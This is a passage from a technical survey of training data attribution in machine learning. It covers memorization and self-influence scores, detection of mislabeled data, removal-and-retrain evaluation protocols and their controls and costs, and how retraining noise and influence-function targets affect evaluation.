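This weakens the first version's argument that the model gets a repeated instance right "simply because it has been observed". That is a claim about memorization, and it is true of only some training instances. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how far a model memorizes an instance by comparing models trained with and without it:

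$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } z_i \mid \text{trained with } z_i) - P(\text{correct on } z_i \mid \text{trained without } z_i),$$

where "correct" means that the model predicts the recorded label. The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training. If an ordinary cat is classified correctly 99% of the time with it in the training set and 97% without it, its memorization score is only 0.02. The model would almost certainly have recognized it anyway. A cat with the wrong label "truck" might go from 95% to 1%, which gives 0.94, because almost nothing else in the data would lead the model to call it a truck.

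A method that accurately estimates deletion effects should therefore tend to pass this test for memorized instances and may well fail it for ordinary ones. Its success rate would depend partly on how much the model memorizes, so a low rate wouldn't show that the method is bad.

### Self-influence and wrong labels

The diagonal entries in the table of scores are the instances' self-influences. For the influence function, the entry for $z_i$ is $\langle g(z_i), H^{-1} g(z_i) \rangle$, or roughly $N$ times the leave-one-out effect of $z_i$ on its own loss. Both gradients use the recorded label, even if the model predicts another one. Self-influence therefore measures how much the model's fit to an instance's label depends on having that instance in the training set. Feldman and Zhang's memorization score is closely related but measures the change in accuracy instead of loss.

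Mislabeled training instances tend to have high self-influence. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, explains that these instances are outliers and that training on them lowers the loss for the incorrect label. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that clean instances usually have low self-influence because other data support them. Sorting the training set from highest to lowest self-influence should therefore put many of the mislabeled instances near the top, where a person can check them.

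Koh and Liang tested whether self-influence helps find wrong labels, using 4,147 training e-mails after flipping 10% of the labels between spam and non-spam. They simulated a person checking e-mails in order of self-influence and correcting the flipped labels. This repaired the data faster than checking e-mails at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips.

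*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) ran a similar experiment on handwritten digits, assigning random labels to 10% of the training images. It ranked the images using the proximal Bregman response function, a quantity that influence functions closely approximate in neural networks. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, about four times as many as a random 20% would be expected to contain.

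*f-INE* (2025) introduces a method that allows for randomness in training. When 20% of the digit labels were wrong, the method's recall (the share of wrong labels it found) was almost identical to TracIn's. Its recall was on average 3.83% higher than the influence function's and 13.85% higher than TRAK's.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because a randomly chosen label is often obviously wrong. The TracIn paper tried to make its errors more realistic by first training a model on correct data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* also ranked the original digits, without planting any errors. Most of the top-ranked images looked unlike their labeled class and could plausibly be mislabeled, but there is no list of known errors to check them against.

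Mislabeled and correctly labeled instances can both have high self-influence. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) uses it to find correctly labeled instances that go against a misleading pattern in the data. If nearly all the cows in a dataset stand on grass, a cow on a beach could have high self-influence because few other images support its label. Deleting the instances with the highest self-influence could therefore remove the most useful training examples.

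A method can pass the instance test without being able to find wrong labels. Finding them requires self-influence to be higher for mislabeled instances than for clean ones, while the instance test requires each instance to score higher for itself than any other instance does for the same query. Grad-Cos passes the instance test perfectly, but its self-influence can't reveal wrong labels because every instance scores exactly 1 for itself. With Grad-Dot, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, so badly fitted instances have high self-influence, but they can also outscore other instances when those instances are the query.

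A method can find wrong labels or pass the instance test without being able to explain predictions on new inputs. For example, a method could use the influence function's scores for each training instance's influence on itself and random numbers for every other pair. It would find wrong labels exactly as well as the influence function does, but its explanation for any test image would be random. Another method could return the query if it is in the training set and a random instance otherwise. It would pass every instance test without using the model.

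## How removal-and-retrain evaluations are set up

The removal-and-retrain test can show whether a prediction would have been different without the returned training instances, which the label, subclass and instance tests can't. But its result depends on choices such as how many instances to delete and what to compare the change with.

### The procedure

For an image classifier and a test photograph that it labels "cat", the test works as follows:

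1. Train the model on the full training set, ideally several times with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data.
2. Choose the queries, such as test photographs that the model classifies correctly.
3. Rank the training instances for each query, with those that most support the prediction at the top.
4. Delete the top $k$ instances.
5. Retrain on the remaining data with the same architecture and settings.
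6. Measure how the model's output for the query has changed.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with a control, such as $k$ randomly chosen instances, and compare the two changes.

Write $\bar\ell(z_q)$ for the query's loss averaged over models trained on the full data, and $\bar\ell_{-T}(z_q)$ for the average after deleting a set $T$. The effect of the deletion is

$$\Delta_T(z_q) = \bar\ell_{-T}(z_q) - \bar\ell(z_q).$$

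If $T$ is the explanation and $C$ is a control set of the same size, the advantage of the explanation is

$$\Delta_T(z_q) - \Delta_C(z_q) = \bar\ell_{-T}(z_q) - \bar\ell_{-C}(z_q).$$

The loss of the original models cancels out, so an unusually good or bad original model can't distort this comparison.

If a score gives helpful instances negative values, as Koh and Liang's original formula does, step 3 must reverse the ranking. Otherwise the test deletes the instances that hurt the prediction, and the query's loss should fall.

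In step 5, some researchers have saved time by continuing to train from the trained parameters without the deleted instance. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, warn that the result may reflect the extra training instead of the deletion, especially if the network hadn't converged. Retraining from scratch avoids this problem. But "the same settings" is still ambiguous, because a network trained for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data) takes fewer steps on a smaller training set. The difference is trivial after deleting ten images but large after deleting half the data. A control trained on a set of the same reduced size takes the same number of steps, so it also accounts for this difference.

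### From deleting pixels to deleting training instances

The test is based on one that Hooker and colleagues designed for input features. Their test takes the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest in each image, replaces them with an uninformative average color, and retrains the network on the altered images. If the pixels mattered, accuracy should fall sharply. Without retraining, accuracy might fall simply because the network had never seen images with blanked-out patches.

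Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, adapted this test to training instances. Deleting a whole instance is cleaner in one respect because it leaves nothing in its place, whereas a blanked-out patch of an image still has a shape that may reveal the class. It also leaves the query unchanged, while the pixel test has to alter the test images as well as the training images.

Deleting training images shrinks the training set and can shift its mix of classes, whereas blanking out pixels does neither. Suppose there are 5,500 training images in ten equal classes, and a method selects 110 cat images, 2% of the data, to explain a "cat" prediction. Deleting them reduces the share of cats from 10% to about 8.2%, which could make the retrained model slightly less likely to predict "cat" for any image. Deleting 110 randomly chosen cat images causes the same shift, so this same-class control separates the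 effect of the shift from the effect of the particular images selected.

The instance test also requires much more retraining than the pixel test. Researchers can alter all the images in the pixel test at once and retrain a single network, because each image has its own saliency map. In the instance test, each query has its own list of training instances to delete. Deleting the lists for 100 queries together would mix up their effects, so testing each explanation separately requires at least 100 retrained models.

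### One query at a time, or many together

Pooling avoids most of this cost. The evaluator adds up each training instance's scores over a set $Q$ of queries,

$$R_{\text{pool}}(z_i) = \sum_{z_q \in Q} R(z_q, z_i),$$

and deletes the instances with the highest totals. One retrained model then serves for all the queries. The accuracy-loss measure of Zhang and colleagues is a pooled test of this kind.

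Brophy and Lowd used pooling to test TREX, their method for explaining ensembles of decision trees. TREX trains a simpler model to imitate the ensemble and writes each of that model's predictions as a sum over training instances, as the representer score does. They pooled the explanations for 50 random test instances, deleted training data in steps of 10% up to 90%, and measured accuracy after each step. They repeated the experiment 20 times on each of four datasets. Deleting the instances that TREX ranked highest generally reduced accuracy soonest and by the most.

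TREX's win is weaker than it sounds because the comparison left out one of its main rivals, LeafInfluence, the influence function for decision trees, which was too slow to include. On the Adult dataset, which records people's incomes, LeafInfluence took about 1,500 seconds to explain one prediction. At that rate, 50 explanations would take about 21 hours, and repeating them 20 times would take about 17 days.

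A pooled test can show that a method finds valuable training data without showing that it explains individual predictions. A method could ignore the query and assign each training instance a fixed value, for example by returning the same three photographs for every cat. If the instances with high values are important to the model as a whole, deleting them will reduce its accuracy, and the method will do well on the test.

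The choice between the per-query and pooled versions affects which method ranks best. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) ran both versions on gradient-boosted trees, which are ensembles where each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In the per-query version, the best-ranked method was LeafRefit, which keeps the tree structure fixed and recalculates the leaf values without a given training instance. In the pooled version, BoostIn (an adaptation of TracIn to trees) and a simplified form of LeafInfluence ranked well above the other methods, including LeafRefit.

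Their pooled version tests explanation even less directly. They calculated scores for a tenth of the test examples, deleted training data in steps of 5% up to 50%, and measured the loss on the other test examples. Deleting the instances chosen by BoostIn raised this loss 2.2 times as much as random deletion did. BoostIn had therefore found data that the model needed in general, since the loss was measured on different test examples from those used to calculate the scores.

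### How much to delete

In their per-query version, Brophy and colleagues deleted 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of the training data for each of 100 random test examples. These amounts are much closer to what a user would see than the 90% in the TREX experiment, but even 0.1% of 50,000 images is 50 images, more than most people would look through. Deleting 2% removes 1,000 images, so that test mostly evaluates the part of the ranking that no user sees.

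Another drawback of large deletions is that they may have little effect on accuracy. When Brophy and Lowd deleted 90% of the training data at random, accuracy stayed fairly high on all four datasets. One of them, Census, has nearly 300,000 records, so a tenth of it is still a large training set. If random deletion has little effect, many instances must be interchangeable, and an evaluation must remove a great deal of data before any difference in accuracy appears.

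Very small deletions can mislead too. Brophy and colleagues ranked training instances by their exact leave-one-out effects, which researchers often treat as the gold standard, and deleted them one at a time. The first deletion necessarily raised the query's loss more than any other method's first deletion, because the ranking puts the instance with the largest effect first. But the loss then dropped and leveled off. On average, deleting the top two instances had less effect than deleting only the top one. In the tests with larger deletions, the leave-one-out ranking did only marginally better than random choice.

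The researchers' explanation is that deleting even one instance can change where the trees split the data. The leave-one-out ranking favors instances whose deletion happens to change the splits in a way that worsens the prediction for the query. Deleting the first instance changes the trees, so the effects measured for the other instances no longer apply. LeafRefit, which differs from leave-one-out retraining only in ignoring such changes, soon overtook the leave-one-out ranking as more instances were deleted. A method can therefore be perfect at $k=1$ and poor at $k=50$, so a result for one value of $k$ is weak evidence about the others.

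One remedy is to recalculate the scores after each deletion, which improved every method that Brophy and colleagues tried except random choice. Recalculating is better for finding a set of instances whose deletion has a large effect, but the resulting ranking comes from a series of models that the user never sees. The fixed ranking is a fairer test of an explanation because it is the ranking for the original model, which is the one shown to the user.

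### Loss, prediction or accuracy

The change in the query's loss is the most sensitive measure of a deletion's effect. Suppose the probability of "cat" falls from 0.99 to 0.60 after the deletion. The loss rises by 0.50, but the prediction is still "cat". In a two-class task, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction but raises the loss by only 0.04. Counting changed predictions therefore gives a lot of weight to queries already close to the boundary. However, a changed prediction is easy to understand, because it means the model would have given a different answer without these instances.

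A few queries can dominate the average loss. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) deleted the five nearest neighbors of each of 500 handwritten digits. The loss rose by 0.019 on average, but for one digit it rose by 11.1. That digit contributes $11.1/500 = 0.022$ to the average, so the loss for the other 499 digits fell slightly on average. Reporting the median or the whole distribution would reveal this.

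To handle differences in scale between datasets, Brophy and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks. This prevents one dataset from dominating but hides how far ahead the best method was, so they also reported how much each method raised the loss relative to random deletion.

Accuracy is the natural measure for pooled tests, but it can be insensitive. In the TREX experiment on the Amazon dataset, where the task is to predict whether an employee gets access to a resource, five quite different kinds of model all had an accuracy between 0.939 and 0.947. Nearest neighbors and a linear model did almost as well as a tree ensemble, so deleting training instances could considerably damage what the ensemble has learned before its accuracy drops by more than a percentage point.

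Each of these measures needs a label for the query. As in the label test, this should be the label the model predicted, even when that label is wrong. Bae and colleagues avoid the issue by using only test inputs the model classifies correctly, so their results don't show how well the methods explain errors, which are often the predictions developers most want explained.

### Controls, and a comparison without one

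The choice of control determines what a positive result means:

| Control | What it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the full data | Differences between training runs |
| Deleting random instances from the whole training set | Differences between training runs, and the smaller training set |
| Deleting random instances of the query's class | Differences between training runs, the smaller training set and the shift in class mix |

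As a control, Brophy and colleagues removed random instances from the whole training set, and Bae and colleagues removed random instances of the query's class. The same-class control is harder to beat because it already uses the model's prediction.

Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment shows how hard the results are to interpret without a control. They wanted to know whether deleting a query's nearest neighbors changes its prediction, and whether deleting the instances selected with the influence function changes it more. They found neighbors by cosine similarity in the network's last layer, which they chose after comparing the layers with a version of the label test. For photographs from CIFAR10, the nearest neighbor had the predicted label 33% of the time in the first layer and 88% in the last. For handwritten digits, the figures were 96% and 99.8%.

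They then deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 instances and retrained, using 500 queries for nearest neighbors and 100 for the influence function. The table gives the share of queries whose predicted label changed.

| Dataset and method | 1 deleted | 5 deleted | 10 deleted | 15 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, nearest neighbors | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Digits, influence function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
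| CIFAR10, nearest neighbors | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR10, influence function | 23% | 19% | 22% | 19% | 21% |

On CIFAR10, more than a fifth of the predictions changed after one of the 50,000 training photographs was deleted. Deleting 20 changed no more predictions than deleting one, which is hard to explain if the deletions are the cause. Even more strangely, after the nearest neighbors were deleted, the average loss fell at every value of $k$, and the loss rose for only about three queries in ten.

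A more likely cause is the retraining itself. Yadav and Chaudhuri compared the retrained models with the original model and don't mention a control model retrained on the full data. If two networks trained on the same data disagree on about 20% of photographs, retraining could produce all the changes in the CIFAR10 rows without any deletion. If the original network also had a higher loss than most, the loss would usually fall after retraining. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest instead that the remaining images contain enough information to make up for the deleted ones. That could explain why $k$ makes no difference, but not why so many predictions changed.

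The experiment also can't establish whether nearest neighbors are as good as the influence function. To save time, Yadav and Chaudhuri looked for influential instances in a random sample of 1,000 training images, 2% of CIFAR10. On average, such a sample contains only 0.4 of the 20 most influential images in the full set. The nearest-neighbor search was not restricted in this way. They acknowledge that the sampling may explain why the two methods looked so similar.

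### What the retraining costs

Bae and colleagues used a more careful protocol to test SOURCE, their method for estimating the effect of deleting training instances. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and estimates how an instance's influence carries through each segment to the final model. Unlike the influence function, it doesn't assume that training has converged.

They first trained five models on the full data and chose 100 test inputs that all five classified correctly. For each input and method, they deleted the top $k$ instances for six increasing values of $k$. They trained three models on each reduced training set and checked whether the input was now misclassified on average. This requires up to

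$$100 \text{ queries} \times 6 \text{ values of } k \times 3 \text{ seeds} = 1{,}800 \text{ retrained models}$$

for each method on each dataset. Comparing five methods and a random control would take up to 10,800.

To reduce the number of retraining runs, they stopped testing an input once it had been misclassified. If half of the inputs change at the smallest $k$ and the rest never do, the number of runs falls from 1,800 to 1,050. The result is then the share of inputs that change after deleting *at most* $k$ instances, so it cannot fall as $k$ grows, and chance changes accumulate. If noise alone changes 2% of predictions at each value of $k$, independently, about 11% will have changed by the sixth. The same-class control also accumulates chance changes, so the difference between a method's success rate and the control's is more informative than the method's rate alone.

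The researchers ran the test on two image datasets, a text dataset and a set of rotated digits. Retraining without the examples SOURCE picked changed more predictions than retraining without those picked by the influence function, TracIn, TRAK or last-layer similarity. The advantage was larger for the rotated digits, where the network trained on some rotation angles first and another later, and the researchers deleted images only from the first stage. This setup favors SOURCE because the influence function cannot separate the stages.

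The cost varies widely between protocols:

| Experiment | Deletion | Amount deleted | Measure | Retrained models per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brophy and Lowd | Pooled over 50 queries | 10% to 90% | Accuracy | 180 per dataset |
| Brophy and colleagues, per query | 100 queries | 0.1% to 2% | Loss | 500 per dataset and type of tree ensemble |
| Brophy and colleagues, pooled | Pooled over a tenth of the test set | 5% to 50% | Loss on other test examples | 10 per dataset and type of tree ensemble |
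| Yadav and Chaudhuri, nearest neighbors | 500 queries | 1 to 20 instances | Loss and changed predictions | 2,500 per dataset |
| Bae and colleagues | 100 queries | Six increasing values of $k$ | Changed predictions | Up to 1,800 per dataset |

Yadav and Chaudhuri trained about as many models in total as Bae and colleagues, but trained only one for each deletion and covered five times as many queries. Bae and colleagues trained three for each deletion, so they could average out some of the noise. Given the CIFAR10 results, fewer queries and more seeds would have been a better use of 2,500 models.

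Researchers also reduce computation by making each model faster to train. Bae and colleagues trained on only about 10% of the clothing images in FashionMNIST. Brophy and colleagues could use 22 datasets and four types of tree ensemble because trees train quickly on tabular data. With 500 models for each pairing of dataset and ensemble type, evaluating one method takes up to 44,000 models.

Testing scores on random subsets of the data lets every method and query share the same trained models. Bae and colleagues also trained models on 100 random halves of the training set and checked whether each method's scores predicted the outputs. On CIFAR10 they trained 20 models per subset, or 2,000 in total. Removal-and-retrain can't share models because each method deletes different instances. Its advantage is that it tests the instances a user would see, while a random half of the data contains about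 half of the top-ranked instances and thousands of others.

### The smallest set that changes a prediction

Instead of fixing $k$ and counting changed predictions, an evaluator can look for the smallest deletion that changes a given prediction. The query's *data support* is the smallest set of training instances whose deletion causes the model to misclassify it, averaged over training runs:

$$\text{support}(z_q) = \arg\min_{T} |T| \quad \text{such that models trained without } T \text{ misclassify } z_q \text{ on average}.$$

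A small support means the prediction depends on a few training instances. If deleting 30 particular images changes the model's prediction for a cat photo from "cat" to "dog", those images are a strong counterfactual explanation of the "cat" prediction.

Finding the exact support is impossible in practice, since a training set of 50,000 images has about $3 \times 10^{40}$ subsets of size ten. Instead, the evaluator can rank the instances by a relevance score, delete the top 10, then the top 20, 40 and so on, retrain each time, and estimate where the prediction changes. The result is an upper bound on the size of the support, because a different, smaller set might also change the prediction. A better score gives a tighter bound, so evaluators can compare methods by the size of the sets they produce.

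Datamodels are well suited to this search. A datamodel is a linear regression that predicts a single query's margin based on which training instances were in the training set. The margin is how far the raw output for the correct class exceeds the highest output for any other class. Fitting a datamodel requires training many models on random subsets of the data. The regression gives each training instance a weight, and the predicted drop in margin from deleting a set is the sum of its weights. The best set of size $k$ to delete, according to the datamodel, is therefore the $k$ instances with the largest weights.

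For about half of the CIFAR10 test images, a search guided by datamodels found a set of at most 250 training images, or 0.5% of the training set, whose removal changed the prediction. For a fifth of the test images, fewer than 40 were enough. The other scores tested included TracIn, the influence function and last-layer similarity, and the best of them needed more than 600 deletions per image to change a fifth of the predictions. Someone using only those scores would have concluded that the predictions were much more robust than they are. When deletion fails to change a prediction, the prediction may therefore still depend on a small set of instances that the method didn't find.

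The datamodels in this search required training a huge number of models. TRAK needs much less compute, and its scores from 100 models gave bounds about as tight as those from datamodels fitted on 50,000 models. The evaluator still has to retrain after each deletion to confirm that the prediction changes. Bae and colleagues mention a protocol with eight deletion sizes and 20 seeds, which takes 160 models per query, while their own takes at most 18.

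Bisection can reduce the number of sizes to try. The evaluator starts with a size in the middle, then tries a smaller one if the prediction changed and a larger one if it didn't. With six possible sizes, three trials are enough. But this assumes that if deleting 40 instances changes a prediction, deleting 80 will too. That assumption can fail. With the leave-one-out ranking on decision trees, deleting two instances had less effect than deleting one.

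### Changing labels instead of deleting

Deletion is only one possible intervention. Brophy and colleagues also kept the top-ranked instances in the training set and changed their labels to a chosen target label. To suit the methods to this task, they estimated the effect of a changed label as the effect of removing the original instance and adding a relabeled copy:

$$R(z_q, z_i \to z_i^*) \approx R(z_q, z_i) - R(z_q, z_i^*).$$

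LeafRefit again ranked first, but TREX and a simple measure of tree-path similarity now also did well, and BoostIn fell behind them. A method can therefore be good at finding instances to delete but less good at finding ones to relabel.

Relabeling is a stronger intervention than deletion. Relabeling a cat photograph as "dog" removes its support for "cat" and also adds support for "dog". On CIFAR10, relabeling 35 chosen images was enough to change half of the test predictions, compared with deleting up to 250. A prediction change caused by relabeling is therefore weaker evidence that the prediction originally depended on those instances.

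The reverse design keeps the explanation intact and randomizes the labels of all the other training instances. If the retrained model still predicts "cat", the explanation was enough to support the prediction. Deletion instead tests whether the instances are necessary. Suppose the training set contains 300 near-duplicates of the query and the explanation consists of ten of them. Deleting the ten may not change the prediction, because 290 remain. Keeping the ten and randomizing the other labels could also preserve the prediction, because the ten would have the only reliable labels near the query.

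A poor explanation can also pass the reversed test. Suppose a training set has 6,000 images in ten equal classes, and the test keeps the labels of 100 cats and gives each of the other 5,900 images a random label. Each class receives about 590 of these random labels, so about 690 images are labeled "cat" and about 590 are labeled as each other class. A model that learns only the class frequencies will predict "cat" for every input, so any 100 cats will pass as an explanation. Shuffling the remaining labels among the remaining images, instead of drawing new ones, prevents this by keeping 600 labels in every class. A same-class control is still necessary, because even randomly chosen cats may teach the model enough about cats to recognize the query.

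## Randomness in retraining

The removal-and-retrain test assumes that when a prediction changes after retraining, the deleted instances caused the change. This assumption is safe if the same data always produce the same model, as with L2-regularized logistic regression trained to convergence. Neural networks rarely meet this condition, so their measured deletion effects include retraining noise, the variation between networks trained on the same data.

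Suppose an evaluator trains one network on all the data and another without the explanation $T$. The measured change in the query's loss is

$$\ell_{-T} - \ell = \Delta_T + (e_{-T} - e),$$

where $\Delta_T$ is the average effect over many seeds, and $e_{-T}$ and $e$ are the amounts by which the two runs happen to differ from their averages. Even if the deletion has no average effect, the measured change will almost never be zero.

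### How many runs a small effect needs

Suppose the query's loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, and deleting the explanation raises the average loss by 0.02. With one run per condition, the measured difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.14$, seven times the effect. If the noise is normally distributed, the deletion will appear to lower the loss about 44% of the time.

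With $n$ runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is $0.10\sqrt{2/n}$. Reducing it to 0.01, half the effect, takes $n = 200$, or 400 models to check one explanation. A test at the usual 5% significance level would then detect the effect only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 390 runs per condition. With three runs per condition, the number of seeds Bae and colleagues used for each deletion, the standard error would be 0.08.

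For a standard deviation $\sigma$ and an effect $\Delta$, the same criterion requires $n = 8(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ runs per condition, so an effect of 0.10 would need only eight. The effect of a large deletion is therefore much easier to measure than the effect of deleting the short lists that users see.

Averaging over queries also reduces noise. If 200 queries each get one training run without the explanation and one without a control set, the average difference again has a standard error of 0.01 from retraining noise. The same 400 models can be used to measure either one explanation or a method's average over 200 explanations. The average may show that the method beats the control without showing which of the 200 explanations are right.

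### This trained model or the training procedure

A user who asks why a network labeled a photograph "cat" is asking about that particular network, but retraining with new seeds measures how the training procedure responds to a change in the data.

The average effect across seeds can differ sharply from the effect on a single network. Suppose deleting ten photographs raises the query's loss by 0.5 for one seed in ten and has no effect for the other nine. The average effect is 0.05. The photographs are a wrong explanation for most of the networks, and the average understates their importance tenfold for the rest.

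Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the distinction precise. Let $f$ be the query's loss in one run on a changed dataset, and $\hat f$ a method's prediction of that loss. The expected squared error over seeds is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f)^2] = (\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

A better method can shrink the first term but not the second, because the data don't determine the seed. In the worked example, a method that predicted the average loss perfectly would still be off by about 0.10 for a single network, five times the effect of the deletion.

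### How much the explanations vary

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) measured how much relevance scores change between training runs. K and Søgaard trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images. For each test image, they compared the scores of all the training images between two runs that differed only in initialization, data order or batch size. The table gives the average correlation, followed by the overlap between the two runs' top 10% of training images. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%.

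| Score | New initialization | New data order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.04, 19% | 0.11, 17% | 0.15, 27% |
| Influence function | 0.02, 26% | 0.07, 33% | 0.01, 30% |
| TracIn | 0.78, 56% | 0.85, 79% | 0.74, 75% |
| Representer point | 0.86, 62% | 0.97, 84% | 0.94, 80% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.78, 59% | 0.93, 82% | 0.90, 76% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.96, 55% | 0.98, 71% | 0.97, 72% |

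The exact leave-one-out effects were almost as unstable as the influence function. They differed from one initialization to the next, and mismatched initializations can't explain this because the two models compared for each effect shared an initialization. On a second dataset, of handwritten letters, the effects' correlation between initializations was 0.008.

K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining can't serve as a gold standard for deep networks. They also argue that it doesn't isolate an instance's own contribution. If training skips an instance at some step, every later update starts from different parameters, so the final difference includes changes in the effects of later instances. This argument is weaker if influence means how the model would differ without the instance, since those later changes are also consequences of the removal.

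Their results concern single deletions from classifiers with 95% to 100% accuracy, where most effects must be tiny. Deleting 50 images could give much more stable results. A stable score also isn't necessarily accurate. Raw-pixel similarity, for example, is perfectly stable. In a two-class task, much of Grad-Cos's stability may come from the labels, which are the same in every run.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compare each deletion effect with the noise. They treat the trained model as a random draw from the models that a dataset could produce, which makes the deletion effect a random quantity with a mean and a variance. For each dataset, with and without a given instance, they trained ten networks and took the last five checkpoints of each. For every pair of training and test instances, they then tested whether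 the mean effect differed from zero. This was feasible only because the training sets were tiny, with 150 handwritten digits from three classes or 500 CIFAR10 photographs.

When the initialization varied, the average p-value for the leave-one-out effect was 0.33 on digits and 0.69 on CIFAR10. When only the batches varied, it fell to 0.025 on digits and 0.49 on CIFAR10. Larger models were noisier. On digits, with only the batches varying, the average was 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.37 for a three-layer network and 0.79 for a vision transformer.

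These p-values are better read as a rough index of noise than as error rates. If no deletion had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of about 0.5, but the observed average is 0.69. One possible reason is that each model trained with an instance shares its initialization with one trained without it, while the test calculates the variance over all possible pairings.

Nguyen and colleagues found pairs with a clear effect in most experiments, but such pairs were rare. They recommend evaluating methods only on these pairs. This makes the target more reliable, but it also selects predictions that depend consistently on particular instances, so good results may not carry over to ordinary predictions. Grad-Cos had an average p-value of only 0.003 on the digits when the initialization varied, which Nguyen and colleagues call overconfident because the true effects were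 much less certain.

### What influence functions estimate instead

Noise is not the only cause of the influence function's poor match with retraining. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Basu and colleagues (2021) found that the influence function's accuracy in deep networks was highly sensitive to network width and depth, the strength of the L2 penalty, the method of inverting the Hessian and the choice of query, and concluded that the estimates were "fragile". The 2022 paper instead argues that the calculation is fairly accurate but estimates something other than the effect of retraining from scratch.

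It divides the mismatch into five parts. Three come from differences in what the two procedures aim at:

- The influence function describes a small move away from the trained parameters, whereas retraining starts again from the initial ones and may reach a different solution.
- Damping the Hessian has the effect of penalizing movement away from the trained parameters.
- If the original model hadn't converged, part of the change reflects extra training instead of the missing instance.

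The other two parts are computational errors, one from the linear approximation and one from approximately inverting the Hessian. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch across classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modeling.

The paper therefore defines a target without those three differences, the *proximal Bregman response function*. For a deleted instance $z_i$, it is the solution of

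$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_j(\theta,\hat\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\ell(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data. For the loss used here, $D_j$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities for training instance $j$. The second term rewards a higher loss on the deleted instance, a cat photograph. The third keeps the parameters close to the trained ones, and its strength $\lambda$ equals the damping.

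The paper compares the targets using networks trained on handwritten digits, deleting 20 random training instances one at a time. The table shows how well the influence function's estimates of the change in test loss correlated with each target.

| Network | Retraining from the original initialization | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
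| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions are too few to draw strong conclusions from the individual values in the first two columns. The last column clearly differs from the first two, although its rank correlations are less uniform, at 0.52 for LeNet and 0.76 for ResNet-20.

The high correlations show that the influence function approximates this target well, but not that the target is the right one for an explanation. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the target's unusual objective is tailored to resemble influence functions. The target has nevertheless become a common reference point. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for large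 language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid the original method's unrealistic assumptions.

An influence function can score low on the removal-and-retrain test for two reasons. Its estimate may be inaccurate, or it may accurately describe a local change to the original model that retraining doesn't reproduce.

### Why a small change grows during training

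In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) show that predictions of retraining can fail even without random variation. They examine five assumptions behind influence estimates, including convexity and an invertible Hessian, and find ways to avoid relying on four of them. The remaining one is that a small change in an instance's weight leads to a proportionally small change in the final parameters.

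They derive an upper limit on how far apart two training runs can move when they differ only by a weight $\epsilon$ on some instances. If $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the distance between the final parameters is at most

$$C\epsilon\, S\,(1 + e^{2AS}),$$

where $C$ limits how much the reweighting changes the gradients, and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. An upper limit alone doesn't show that the runs separate this quickly. But when Schioppa and colleagues gave 16 training instances extra weight and kept the batch order fixed, the distance did grow exponentially with $S$, both for BERT, a language model, and for a ResNet image classifier.

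They also reduced the weights of individual training instances and checked after each step how well influence scores predicted the change in test loss. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell to around zero. For ResNet, it was never as high and also declined.

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation. Deleting a photograph can have the same effect as changing the seed, because it slightly changes one update and later updates magnify the difference. The removal did change the result, but deleting an unrelated photograph might have changed it just as much, so a same-class control is still necessary when every run uses the same seed.

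Schioppa and colleagues suggest using influence scores to predict the effect of only a few steps of fine-tuning. To correct a wrong prediction, they relabeled the 50 training instances that most supported it with the query's correct label, then trained for at most 50 steps. The baseline relabeled random instances that had the wrongly predicted label. On film reviews, relabeling the influential instances corrected errors much more often than the baseline. On CIFAR10, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average and needed 6% fewer steps. These results show that the scores can find instances that quickly change the current model but, as with other relabeling tests, they are weak evidence that the original prediction depended on those instances.

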